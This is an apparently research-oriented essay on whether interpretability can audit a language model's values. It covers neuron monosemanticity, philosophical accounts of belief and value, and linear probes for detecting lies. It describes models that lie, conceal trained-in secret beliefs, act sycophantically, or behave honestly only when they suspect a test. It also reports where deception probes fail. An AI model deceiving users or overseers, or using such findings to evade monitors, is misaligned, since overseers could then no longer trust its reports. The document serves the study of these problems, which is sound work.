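The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so the share of single-job poles falls if weak activations count. For strong activations alone, Cammarata puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. That estimate comes from relatively small samples, and Cammarata advises against reading any of these numbers precisely. Counting poles can also miss neurons that combine unrelated concepts, since a neuron that stood for honesty when positive and politeness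 when negative would count as two clean poles but would not be a discrete unit.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes more guarded claims. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its groups of neurons ("experts") on each token. They found that most neurons have either a single type of function or one that matters far more than the rest, but they acknowledge that some are polysemantic. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easy test for an audit to rely on. Passages about lying should be easy to tell apart from recipes, but an auditor needs to know whether a neuron for lying also fires on honest mistakes.

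### How few neurons a task can need

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, approached the question from the other end, by asking how many neurons Llama-3.1-8B needs for one task. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "like" over "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on $m$, the difference between the two words' scores, and kept the top ones as a circuit. They then tested the circuit in two ways:

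$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{rest}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

They measured $m_{\text{circuit}}$ with every neuron outside the circuit fixed at its average activation, and $m_{\text{rest}}$ with the circuit's neurons fixed instead. They measured $m_{\text{full}}$ on the unmodified model and $m_{\text{none}}$ with every neuron fixed. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

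About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to both. Circuits made of SAE features were no sparser, so neurons were as good a starting point on this task. Circuits built from the MLP layers' outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons inside those layers. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

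Subject-verb agreement is a narrow rule with two possible answers. One could run the same test on sycophancy, taking $m$ to be the score for "Canberra" minus the score for "Sydney" after a user has insisted on Sydney, but 200 neurons might not be enough.

Some apparent polysemanticity also disappears when we look at what a neuron does as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". In the paper's sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is good evidence against arbitrary packing on any single occasion, but a neuron's contribution could still serve different purposes in different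 contexts.

### Objections to the new picture

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His figure may be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone can label every neuron and still not know how the neurons produce a decision together. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

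Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of expert neurons on each token and found that the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by just 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested the claim that few neurons matter at a time by allowing the same 2.9% rise in 23 models and measuring how many neurons each had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families, whose models run all their neurons on every token, by 1.4 to 6.1 times. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse when the count includes its "shared expert", a group of neurons that is always on. Under Goodfire's rule, it then keeps about 18% of its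 active neurons.

These counts cover everything a model needs to predict a word, including grammar and spelling, so they don't give the number of neurons per concept. But they do show that an auditor could not simply read through the important neurons behind a reply. inneratom-ai has yet to publish a planned test of the 90% claim itself.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components gave more complete explanations that were also easier to interpret. This is weak evidence against neurons as units of explanation in current language models, particularly if Cammarata is right that newer architectures produce cleaner neurons.

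Linsefors (2026) raises a different objection, accepting most of the new findings but limiting what follows from them. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors argues that models compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while auditors' usual tools still suffer from interference, because probes and steering vectors mostly work on the residual stream. It would also explain why the two sides can disagree about how tidy the same model is. Chan's distinction in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* already implied that evidence about neurons would not settle the question for the residual stream, or vice versa.

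### Evidence from harm and refusal

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons work for one value-relevant concept, harmful text. They chose neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and what each neuron adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

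So individual neurons carry usable information about harm. The trained classifiers may do better because more of the information lies in neurons that nobody selected, or only because labelled examples show what the evaluator counts as harmful, which a neuron's description may not match.

Refusal provides better evidence for a discrete unit. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to attention heads, which weight information from an earlier token by comparing a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from the earlier one. Harm-detection features in the keys combined with a refusal feature in the query to lower the correct answer's attention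 score, so the heads stopped attending to it.

Steering against that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. This recovered 44.9 of the 51.9 percentage points lost, or 87%, which is close to what an auditor looking for a single unit would hope for. But the result is for a refusal feature in one model and one question format. Several features were involved in detecting the harm, so an auditor who found the refusal feature would know how the model withholds an answer without knowing which requests it treats as harmful. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

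### The strong feature hypothesis

It is tempting to generalise from one such feature to all concepts. Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team who was writing in a personal capacity, warns against assuming too much in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Some concepts clearly have directions. The claim that a model's activations consist entirely of such features is much stronger, and one can break it into three premises:

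1. A single number $x_i$ captures how strongly each concept is present.
2. Projecting the activation onto the concept's direction approximately recovers that number, so $x_i \approx \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$.
3. The activation is the sum of all the concepts the model uses, $\mathbf{a} = \sum_i x_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$.

Concepts that need a region with several dimensions violate the first premise, and codes that work like lookup tables violate the second. The third premise can fail even when the first two hold.

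Suppose a model represents requests along three orthogonal directions: deception $(1,0,0)$, taking property $(0,1,0)$ and violence $(0,0,1)$. Its later layers also contain circuits that respond specifically to fraud, along $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$. A request for help with a fraud produces the activation $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$, which can be described either as deception and taking property, each at strength 0.71, or as fraud at strength 1. Both descriptions reproduce the activation, but a list that includes all three concepts counts the request twice and gives $(1.41, 1.41, 0)$. The model uses both the deception and fraud directions, and an auditor can read both by projection, but they can't both be entries in a dictionary whose entries add up to the activation. A dictionary that contains fraud might therefore have no entry for deception.

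A defender of the hypothesis can reply that deception, taking property and violence are the real units, because they vary independently, and that fraud is just a combination of them. The units then add up correctly, but the model still has circuits that deal with fraud, and described in terms of the three units, those circuits would look like scattered connections with no obvious purpose. Researchers stopped treating neurons as the basic units for much the same reason.

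Another reply is that the strong hypothesis can be false in general and still hold for the concept an auditor cares about, as it may for refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is fair, but the auditor then has to show that it holds in each case. Cammarata's approach avoids the third premise because the neurons' contributions $h\mathbf{w}$ add up exactly to a layer's output, without a learned dictionary. But nothing guarantees that any of those neurons represents deception.

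### One value in many legible neurons

Even if every neuron in a model represented one clear concept, there might be no neuron for sycophancy. Whether an assistant gives in to a user could depend on separate neurons for confident assertions, praise, mentions of the user's profession and phrases like "you're right". An auditor could label all of these neurons accurately without finding one that represents sycophancy.

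Some arithmetic shows how little each one might reveal. Suppose that each of $n$ neurons is slightly more active when the model is about to give in, by 0.3 standard deviations, and that their activations are normally distributed and otherwise independent. Adding them up gives a detector with

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One neuron gives an AUROC of 0.58, which is barely better than guessing. Twenty-five give 0.86, and a hundred give 0.98. An auditor who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that the model had no representation of sycophancy, although the hundred together predict it almost perfectly. Activations in real models are correlated, so the improvement would be smaller.

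Facts seem to be somewhat spread out across neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A disposition to be honest has to apply in far more situations than a single fact does, so it would be surprising if it involved fewer neurons.

Safety behaviour appears to be spread much more widely than subject-verb agreement. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identifies about 5% of neurons as "safety neurons" in several language models. Replacing these neurons' activations with activations from another run restored over 90% of safety performance on tests with harmful prompts and left general ability intact. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, 5% would be about 23,000 neurons. The neurons most important for safety also overlap significantly with those most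 important for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness require different patterns of activation. This fits Hinton and colleagues' definition of a distributed representation, and high activity in one of these shared neurons could reflect either safety or helpfulness.

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* reports that safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters. This isn't directly comparable with the 5%, which is a share of neurons. The paper also finds that most safety neurons are in the attention layers, which the recent work on MLP neurons doesn't cover, and that they differ between languages. An auditor who located them with English prompts would therefore have to search again before drawing conclusions about the model's behaviour in Thai.

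Interpretable neurons would still be useful to an auditor who could not find a single neuron for a value concept. If a probe for sycophancy relied on a hundred neurons, the auditor could look up what each one responds to, and might find that half of them respond to exclamation marks rather than to sycophancy.

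## Whether having a value requires a discrete internal state

A model with no discrete unit for honesty might still value honesty, so an auditor needs to know what else would count as evidence that it does. Philosophers studied a version of this problem for human beliefs long before large language models existed.

### The argument from distributed memory

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. They focus on beliefs but hold that the argument extends to desires and similar attitudes, which would include values. It has four premises:

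1. Folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want, treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaningful states that cause behaviour and other beliefs.
2. Some networks store information without having any such states.
3. Human memory works like those networks.
4. Nothing in those networks is similar enough to a belief to count as one.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if the third premise is true, there are no beliefs as folk psychology conceives them, but they do not argue for the premise itself.

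A state can be functionally discrete even if it is stored in many places. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. A value could therefore be functionally discrete in a model that has no single neuron, direction or feature for it.

"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" gives two examples that show why folk psychology needs beliefs and desires to be discrete states. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to see her research assistant. Either desire could take her to the office, but we assume there is a fact about which one did. Auditors make the same assumption when they ask whether a model corrected a user because it favours honesty or because it thought the conversation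 was a test.

The network in the paper has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Ramsey and colleagues trained it to classify 16 propositions as true or false. They encoded "Dogs have fur", for example, as eight digits for dogs (11000011) followed by eight for fur (00001111). They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in the training set.

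In a network trained by Ramsey and colleagues, every judgement passes through the same four hidden units, and each connection helps to store many propositions. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have paws played a part in a particular judgement. They trained another network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and no identifiable part of it held the extra fact. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but they share no internal feature that distinguishes them as networks that store it. If values are like this, two language models could both value honesty without sharing an internal feature that an auditor could look for.

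Critics replied that the discrete states might be patterns of activation. When the network evaluates "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, a pattern that corresponds to that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people keep beliefs for years without using them, whereas a network has only one activation pattern at a time. A belief could instead be the lasting disposition to produce the pattern, but they objected that the network's dispositions are inseparable, so one cannot be active while another is inactive.

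They also conceded that a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, though they left it to critics to show that one was likely. Language models now provide some evidence. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) reviews work in which researchers found a middle layer of GPT-J that was crucial to completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they retrained that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised flying to Rome to see the tower. That is close to giving Henry one new belief, but the model still did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is another partly discrete state with a measurable causal role. Neither result concerns honesty, which might be much less separable.

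Other critics attack the premises about folk psychology. Bogdan (2015) denies that common sense assumes any definite architecture of the mind. Quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary idea of tables, but *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* denies that this shows there are no tables. Ramsey and colleagues accept that a better theory often corrects our view of something without showing that it doesn't exist. Copernicus showed that astronomers had been wrong about the planets, while later chemists concluded that phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues call the choice between these outcomes a judgement call. An auditor who finds honesty spread across a whole model faces the same choice, and it depends on what having a value requires.

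### A state, a way of acting or a prediction

One assistant's honesty might consist of many separate habits with no shared internal state, while another assistant might be honest only when it classifies a conversation as a test. Philosophers' accounts of attitudes differ on whether either assistant values honesty.

On representational accounts, having a value means having an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) defends a theory of this kind for belief. To apply such a theory to values, an auditor has to find the state and show that it influences the model's choices. On this view, the assistant with a thousand habits does not value honesty, however well it behaves, though it might have many narrower values. The assistant that is honest only in tests may represent honesty, but as a means of scoring well.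 The auditor could discover this without catching it in a lie during real use, if suppressing its representation of being tested also stopped the honest answers. A failed search is only weak evidence that a model lacks a value, because the auditor may have missed the state.

*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) argues that having an attitude mainly means fitting, closely enough, the pattern of action, feeling and thought that people regard as typical of it, rather than storing a representation. People who value their marriage, for example, put time into resolving tensions and do not seriously consider affairs, and saying that they value it is only a small part of the pattern. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan to get more molybdenum and enjoy succeeding. On this account, they value molybdenum over gold whatever is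 inside them, even if it is balsa wood. Conversely, a brain scanner might find the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in Andi's head, but if Andi guesses three feet and is surprised to learn otherwise, Andi does not believe it. Similarly, finding an honesty direction in a model would not show that the model values honesty if the direction had no effect on its conduct.

By this standard, the assistant with a thousand habits values honesty if the habits cover enough situations, including ones nobody has tried. If they lead it to correct users' factual errors but not to report another AI system's mistakes, it fits the pattern only partly. Schwitzgebel accepts such in-between cases. In his example, Juliet, a philosophy professor, sincerely says that people of all races are equally beautiful, but her spontaneous reactions favour white people. Schwitzgebel says that she "kind of"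 finds them equally beautiful, and that once we have described her dispositions there is nothing more to report. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, dispute that handling in-between cases this way gives the dispositional account an advantage over representational ones.

The assistant that is honest only in tests does not fit the pattern, because honesty includes how one acts when unobserved. Schwitzgebel excuses lapses in abnormal conditions, such as a colleague's failure to be charitable while asleep, but real use is an assistant's normal condition. The auditor therefore has to estimate how the assistant would act when it does not suspect a test. White-box methods can help with this, even though the account does not define values by internal states. When Anthropic suppressed a vector for test awareness, it was in effect trying to measure a disposition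 that ordinary tests might miss.

Another difficulty in applying this account to a language model is that Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives conscious experience a central role, and nobody knows whether language models have any. Schwitzgebel does allow us to disregard parts of a pattern, as we do when we say that dogs have beliefs even though they cannot talk. An auditor could similarly leave out feelings and judge a model by its actions and reasoning.

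On interpretive accounts, a system has a value if attributing it explains and predicts what the system does. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives a rough definition: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains why such an attribution can be more than a useful fiction. He printed frames of 900 black and white dots that formed five bars, with varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer if the noise is low. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. The pattern can be the combined effect of "very many concrete minutiae" and need not come from an orderly mechanism, so many separate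 honest habits could produce a real pattern of honesty.

One can apply the same measure to an audit. Suppose an auditor marks 1,000 conversations as honest or dishonest, and a rule predicts all but a fraction $e$ of them. For someone who already has the prompts, listing the exceptions takes about $1{,}000\,H(e)$ bits, where

$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

If the assistant with a thousand habits is honest 95% of the time, the rule "it is honest" shortens the record from 1,000 bits to about 286, plus a few to state the rule. If the other assistant is honest in 800 conversations and dishonest in 200, its record takes 722 bits under the same rule. If the rule "it is honest when the conversation looks like a test" has only 10 exceptions, the record takes 81 bits, plus the bits needed to specify what looks like a test.

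Both rules describe real patterns. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates the noise, while Brown uses a complicated pattern that predicts some of it. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them is right. An auditor has to choose between the two rules, because they predict different conduct once the model is in use. If all 1,000 conversations look like tests, both rules fit equally well and the simpler one gives the shorter description, so an interpretive audit that samples only tests can wrongly credit the model with honesty.

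### Concepts are not yet goals

An auditor who searches inside the model has to find more than a concept. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, a system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition, such as that the user is deceived, could be something the model believes, wants or supposes. Chalmers calls the project of identifying these attitudes "propositional interpretability". Its long-term goal is "thought logging", which would list a model's goals, judgements and degrees of confidence as it runs.

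Chalmers does not think a model needs sentence-like storage, or an architecture built around beliefs and desires, to have a value. An auditor also doesn't need to settle whether models have minds. Even a thermostat has a goal in a weak sense, and that sense is enough for an auditor who wants to know what a model will pursue.

Existing methods are better suited to detecting beliefs than goals. To train a probe for a belief, researchers need examples of true and false propositions. To train one for a goal, they need to know which goals the model has, which is what the audit is meant to find out. Model organisms avoid this problem only for the goals that researchers have deliberately trained into them. Sparse autoencoders can be trained without labelled examples, but Chalmers sees no clear evidence that they capture attitudes such as goals. Researchers labelled one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet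 "sycophancy", but Chalmers objects that sycophancy looks more like a disposition than a concept, and that one can be sycophantic without having the concept. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model isn't sycophantic just because the concept wasn't found in its activations.

### Which conditions carry over from belief to value

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They were writing about truth, and only some of their requirements make sense for values.

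Accuracy means that the readings are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer. It is required because true beliefs help to explain a model's success. Accuracy on one dataset is not enough. In earlier work, probes that scored above 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The accuracy condition does not carry over to values, because a preference for approval over honesty, even if bad, isn't false. The nearest substitute is that a reading should predict the model's choices, so the auditor needs behavioural evidence from the start.

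Some coherence tests for belief readings also apply to value readings. Neither kind of reading should change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. Belief readings should also roughly obey the laws of probability, but value readings need not. A model cannot coherently be more confident that it will rain and be windy than that it will rain, but it can coherently value admitting and fixing an error more than admitting it. For values, an auditor can instead check whether preferences are consistent. A model that ranks honesty above approval and approval above brevity should rank honesty above brevity.

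Uniformity means that the same way of decoding the representation works across domains. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, since it lets interpreters read beliefs in new domains. They would grant that a model that tracks the truth piecemeal has beliefs in some sense, but not that it has a single belief-like representation. They report weak evidence against uniformity, since the truth direction seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Uniformity would be just as convenient for auditing values, because a method tested on trivia could then be used on financial advice. But values can apply differently in different settings. An honest assistant can write lines for a liar in a play, so a reading of its honesty that changes there may be correct.

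The criterion of use applies to values as well as beliefs and matters most, but the test has to change. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the test for beliefs with a model that recommends an umbrella for the rain. If an intervention makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should give worse advice, such as taking a newspaper. True beliefs help a model perform well whether it aims to inform or to deceive. Changing a value, by contrast, should change what the model aims at without changing its abilities.

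A change in a model's behaviour may not show whether the auditor has altered its values or its ability to detect when they apply. Pandey made Gemma-2-2B more sycophantic by switching off attention heads. This may have reduced the weight the model gives to correcting users, or it may have stopped the model from detecting the user's mistake in conversation. To tell which, an auditor would have to check what the model represents about the user's claim during the intervention.

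Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. Some stability seems more important for values than for beliefs. A model should revise its belief about a date when a user provides a good source, but if its preference for honesty disappears whenever a user gets annoyed, it probably doesn't value honesty much.

### Recent work on models' values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether belief can be separated from value in a language model. It argues that models select answers likely to satisfy users. Those answers typically have to be both factually correct and morally acceptable, so the selection does not separate knowledge from values. If so, a direction that seems to represent truth might partly represent what users approve of. But Pandey's comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B suggests that the two can be separated, because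 training can change what a model does with its knowledge while leaving much of that knowledge unchanged.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, so an auditor need not rely on a single account. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) relies on behaviour alone. The researchers put questions based on large social surveys to 106 models and conclude that no single fixed set of value scores describes a model's values accurately. They attribute the variation in a model's answers to three interacting factors rather than random noise.

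They also report that advanced models share a stable core of values that doesn't reflect human diversity. This is evidence about how models answer surveys, which is only one of the dispositions that make up a value. Schwitzgebel warns against identifying people's attitudes with what they sincerely endorse, since they may live differently. A model could endorse honesty in every survey and still agree with a user who wrongly says that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

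## Linear probes and the concept of honesty

A model's answers to survey questions don't show whether it will tell the truth elsewhere, so researchers also try to detect dishonesty from its activations, usually with linear probes. A probe can work even if the model has no discrete unit for honesty, which makes probes useful for distributed concepts but their success hard to interpret.

### How to build a probe

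Much recent work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Both Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, and Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it. The recipe is roughly this:

1. Take a set of simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and put each one into two conversations as the model's reply. One conversation opens with "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world". The other asks for a deceptive person instead.
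2. Run the model on both and record the residual stream at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. Leaving those out keeps the probe from learning whether the statement turned out to be true.
3. Fit a logistic classifier that predicts which instruction the model received.
4. Score some ordinary replies and set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them.
5. Test the probe on deception of another kind, such as a simulated trader who conceals insider trading.

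The classifier turns an activation $\mathbf{a}$ into a probability of deception:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the deceptive conversations and close to 0 for the honest ones. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to fit noise. The score of a whole reply is the average of its tokens' scores.

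Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled from all ordinary replies. When they set it using each reply's average score, as described in the method, the probe caught 73.2%.

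The two replies in each training pair are identical, so the label reflects only the instruction, and the probe is never trained on a lie that the model produced itself. The wording of that instruction strongly affects the probe's performance. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts.

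### Why a probe can work without a discrete unit

In the plane described earlier, honesty lies along $(1, 0)$, politeness along $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and formality along $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Reading along honesty's own direction gives 1 for a curt, honest reply but only 0.5 for an honest, polite one. A probe can use other weights, such as $\mathbf{w} = (0.87, 0.5)$. Honesty then contributes 0.87 and politeness contributes nothing, so the probe detects honesty equally well in curt and polite replies. Training will tend to find such weights if the examples include both kinds of reply.

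If the examples include no formal replies, though, the training data don't show that formality contributes $-0.87$ to the score. An honest formal reply then scores 0, the same as a dishonest casual one. The probe would appear perfect on data like its training data but fail on formal text such as a letter from a bank.

In principle, a linear probe can detect a concept spread over many neurons as easily as one stored in a single neuron, because it learns a weight for each neuron.

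A successful probe therefore shows that information about the label can be read linearly from the model's activations on texts like those tested (decodability). It doesn't show that the model uses the information, or even that the information is about honesty. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that a linear probe could decode a model's "True" or "False" answer from its activations under both truthful and deceptive instructions. That probe decodes what the model will say, which may differ from what it believes when it is instructed to deceive.

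Two decoding scores also can't be compared to see which concept matters more to a model. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give an example from a speech model, where probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The scores don't show which of these shapes the activations more. The paper therefore reverses the procedure. It predicts the activations from a list of known properties, drops one property, and measures how much the unexplained share of the variance rises:

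$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\text{squared prediction error}}{\text{total variation in the activations}}$$

For honesty, the list might include the instruction, the topic, the wording and whether the reply is a lie. If dropping the last property made no difference, a lie probe would probably be picking up one of the others. Shen and colleagues point out that this test is still observational. To show that the model uses a property, researchers have to intervene, as Pandey did by switching off attention heads. The probe's own weights may be the wrong choice for an intervention, because weights that cancel interference don't necessarily point in the direction the model uses to store the concept.

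### What counts as a lie

A probe also depends on its labels, and lies are difficult to label. Most of this research counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. Cooney and colleagues note that everyday usage usually also requires an intention to deceive. A false statement alone is not enough under either definition, because a model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it or might say it by reflex.

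Researchers usually establish what a model believes by asking it the same question when it has no reason to lie. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open-weight models generated. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the simplest part of the benchmark labels a reply a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly.

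This method assumes that the belief carries over from the neutral conversation to the one with the lie, which is doubtful in role-play. A model told that it is a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer will deny that the Earth travels around the Sun. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, and argues that users see the same false content whatever the internal reason for it. Cooney and colleagues allow that a role-playing model might sincerely adopt the false belief and so not be lying. Whether a probe is wrong not to flag the astronomer's denial therefore depends on which view one takes.

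Models trained to lie raise the same problem. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. AuditBench, for instance, had checked only its models' behaviour. Another organism, trained to secretly believe that its user is female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time on new tasks.

They therefore trained 13 organisms whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. When translating "I went to the bakery" into French, one of them reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. The written reasoning is good evidence of belief. But proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method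 already detects.

On these organisms, the median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, which suggests that a badly placed threshold contributed to the drop. The probe also did badly when Cooney and colleagues merely prompted a model to keep the gender secret, so training alone doesn't explain the drop. Another probe, which reads the activation where the model answers the question "did you lie?", worked well on the prompted secret but fell to 0.65 on the trained organisms. A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the organisms had been chosen because their beliefs showed up in that reasoning.

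### Probes on other kinds of lie

*Liars' Bench* tests whether a probe trained on one kind of lie detects others. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of instructions performed close to chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, looked for the causes. They first trained probes on 1,000 examples in which every lie was a fabrication (a direct false statement) and tested them on four of the datasets. The table gives the AUROC of these logistic probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on half of the test dataset, using the deeper layer and a follow-up question about deception.

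| Dataset | The lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Claims to be something it isn't, such as human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

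The high scores in the last column show that something in the activations separates lies from honest replies in every dataset, but the probes trained on other datasets didn't capture it. The score of 0.13 on the last dataset means that the probe ranks the honest reply as more deceptive in 87 of 100 pairs. An auditor could reverse such a probe, but only after seeing labelled lies of that kind, and the reversed probe would fail on the first dataset.

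No single layer worked best on every test. The deeper layer helped with claims about identity and the gender secret, but it turned a weak detector of wrong answers into one that pointed the wrong way. The best type of lie to train on also varied by test. Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on exaggerations alone, on omissions alone and on a mixture of all three types. At the shallower layer, exaggerations worked best for Convincing Game, fabrications for Harm-Pressure Choice and omissions for the knowledge denials. The mixture was never the best. These comparisons have no significance tests, so small differences mean little.

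Moustafa and colleagues also tested whether sparse autoencoder features would help, using a single layer of Gemma-2-27B. AUROC averaged 0.54 with ordinary activations and 0.53 with the features, across seven kinds of probe and the four datasets. If interference between superposed concepts were the main obstacle, and the autoencoder had separated those concepts, the probes should have done better with the features. But an autoencoder can also lose information, and changing the representation cannot correct training data that teaches a probe the wrong distinction.

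### Checking what a probe has learned

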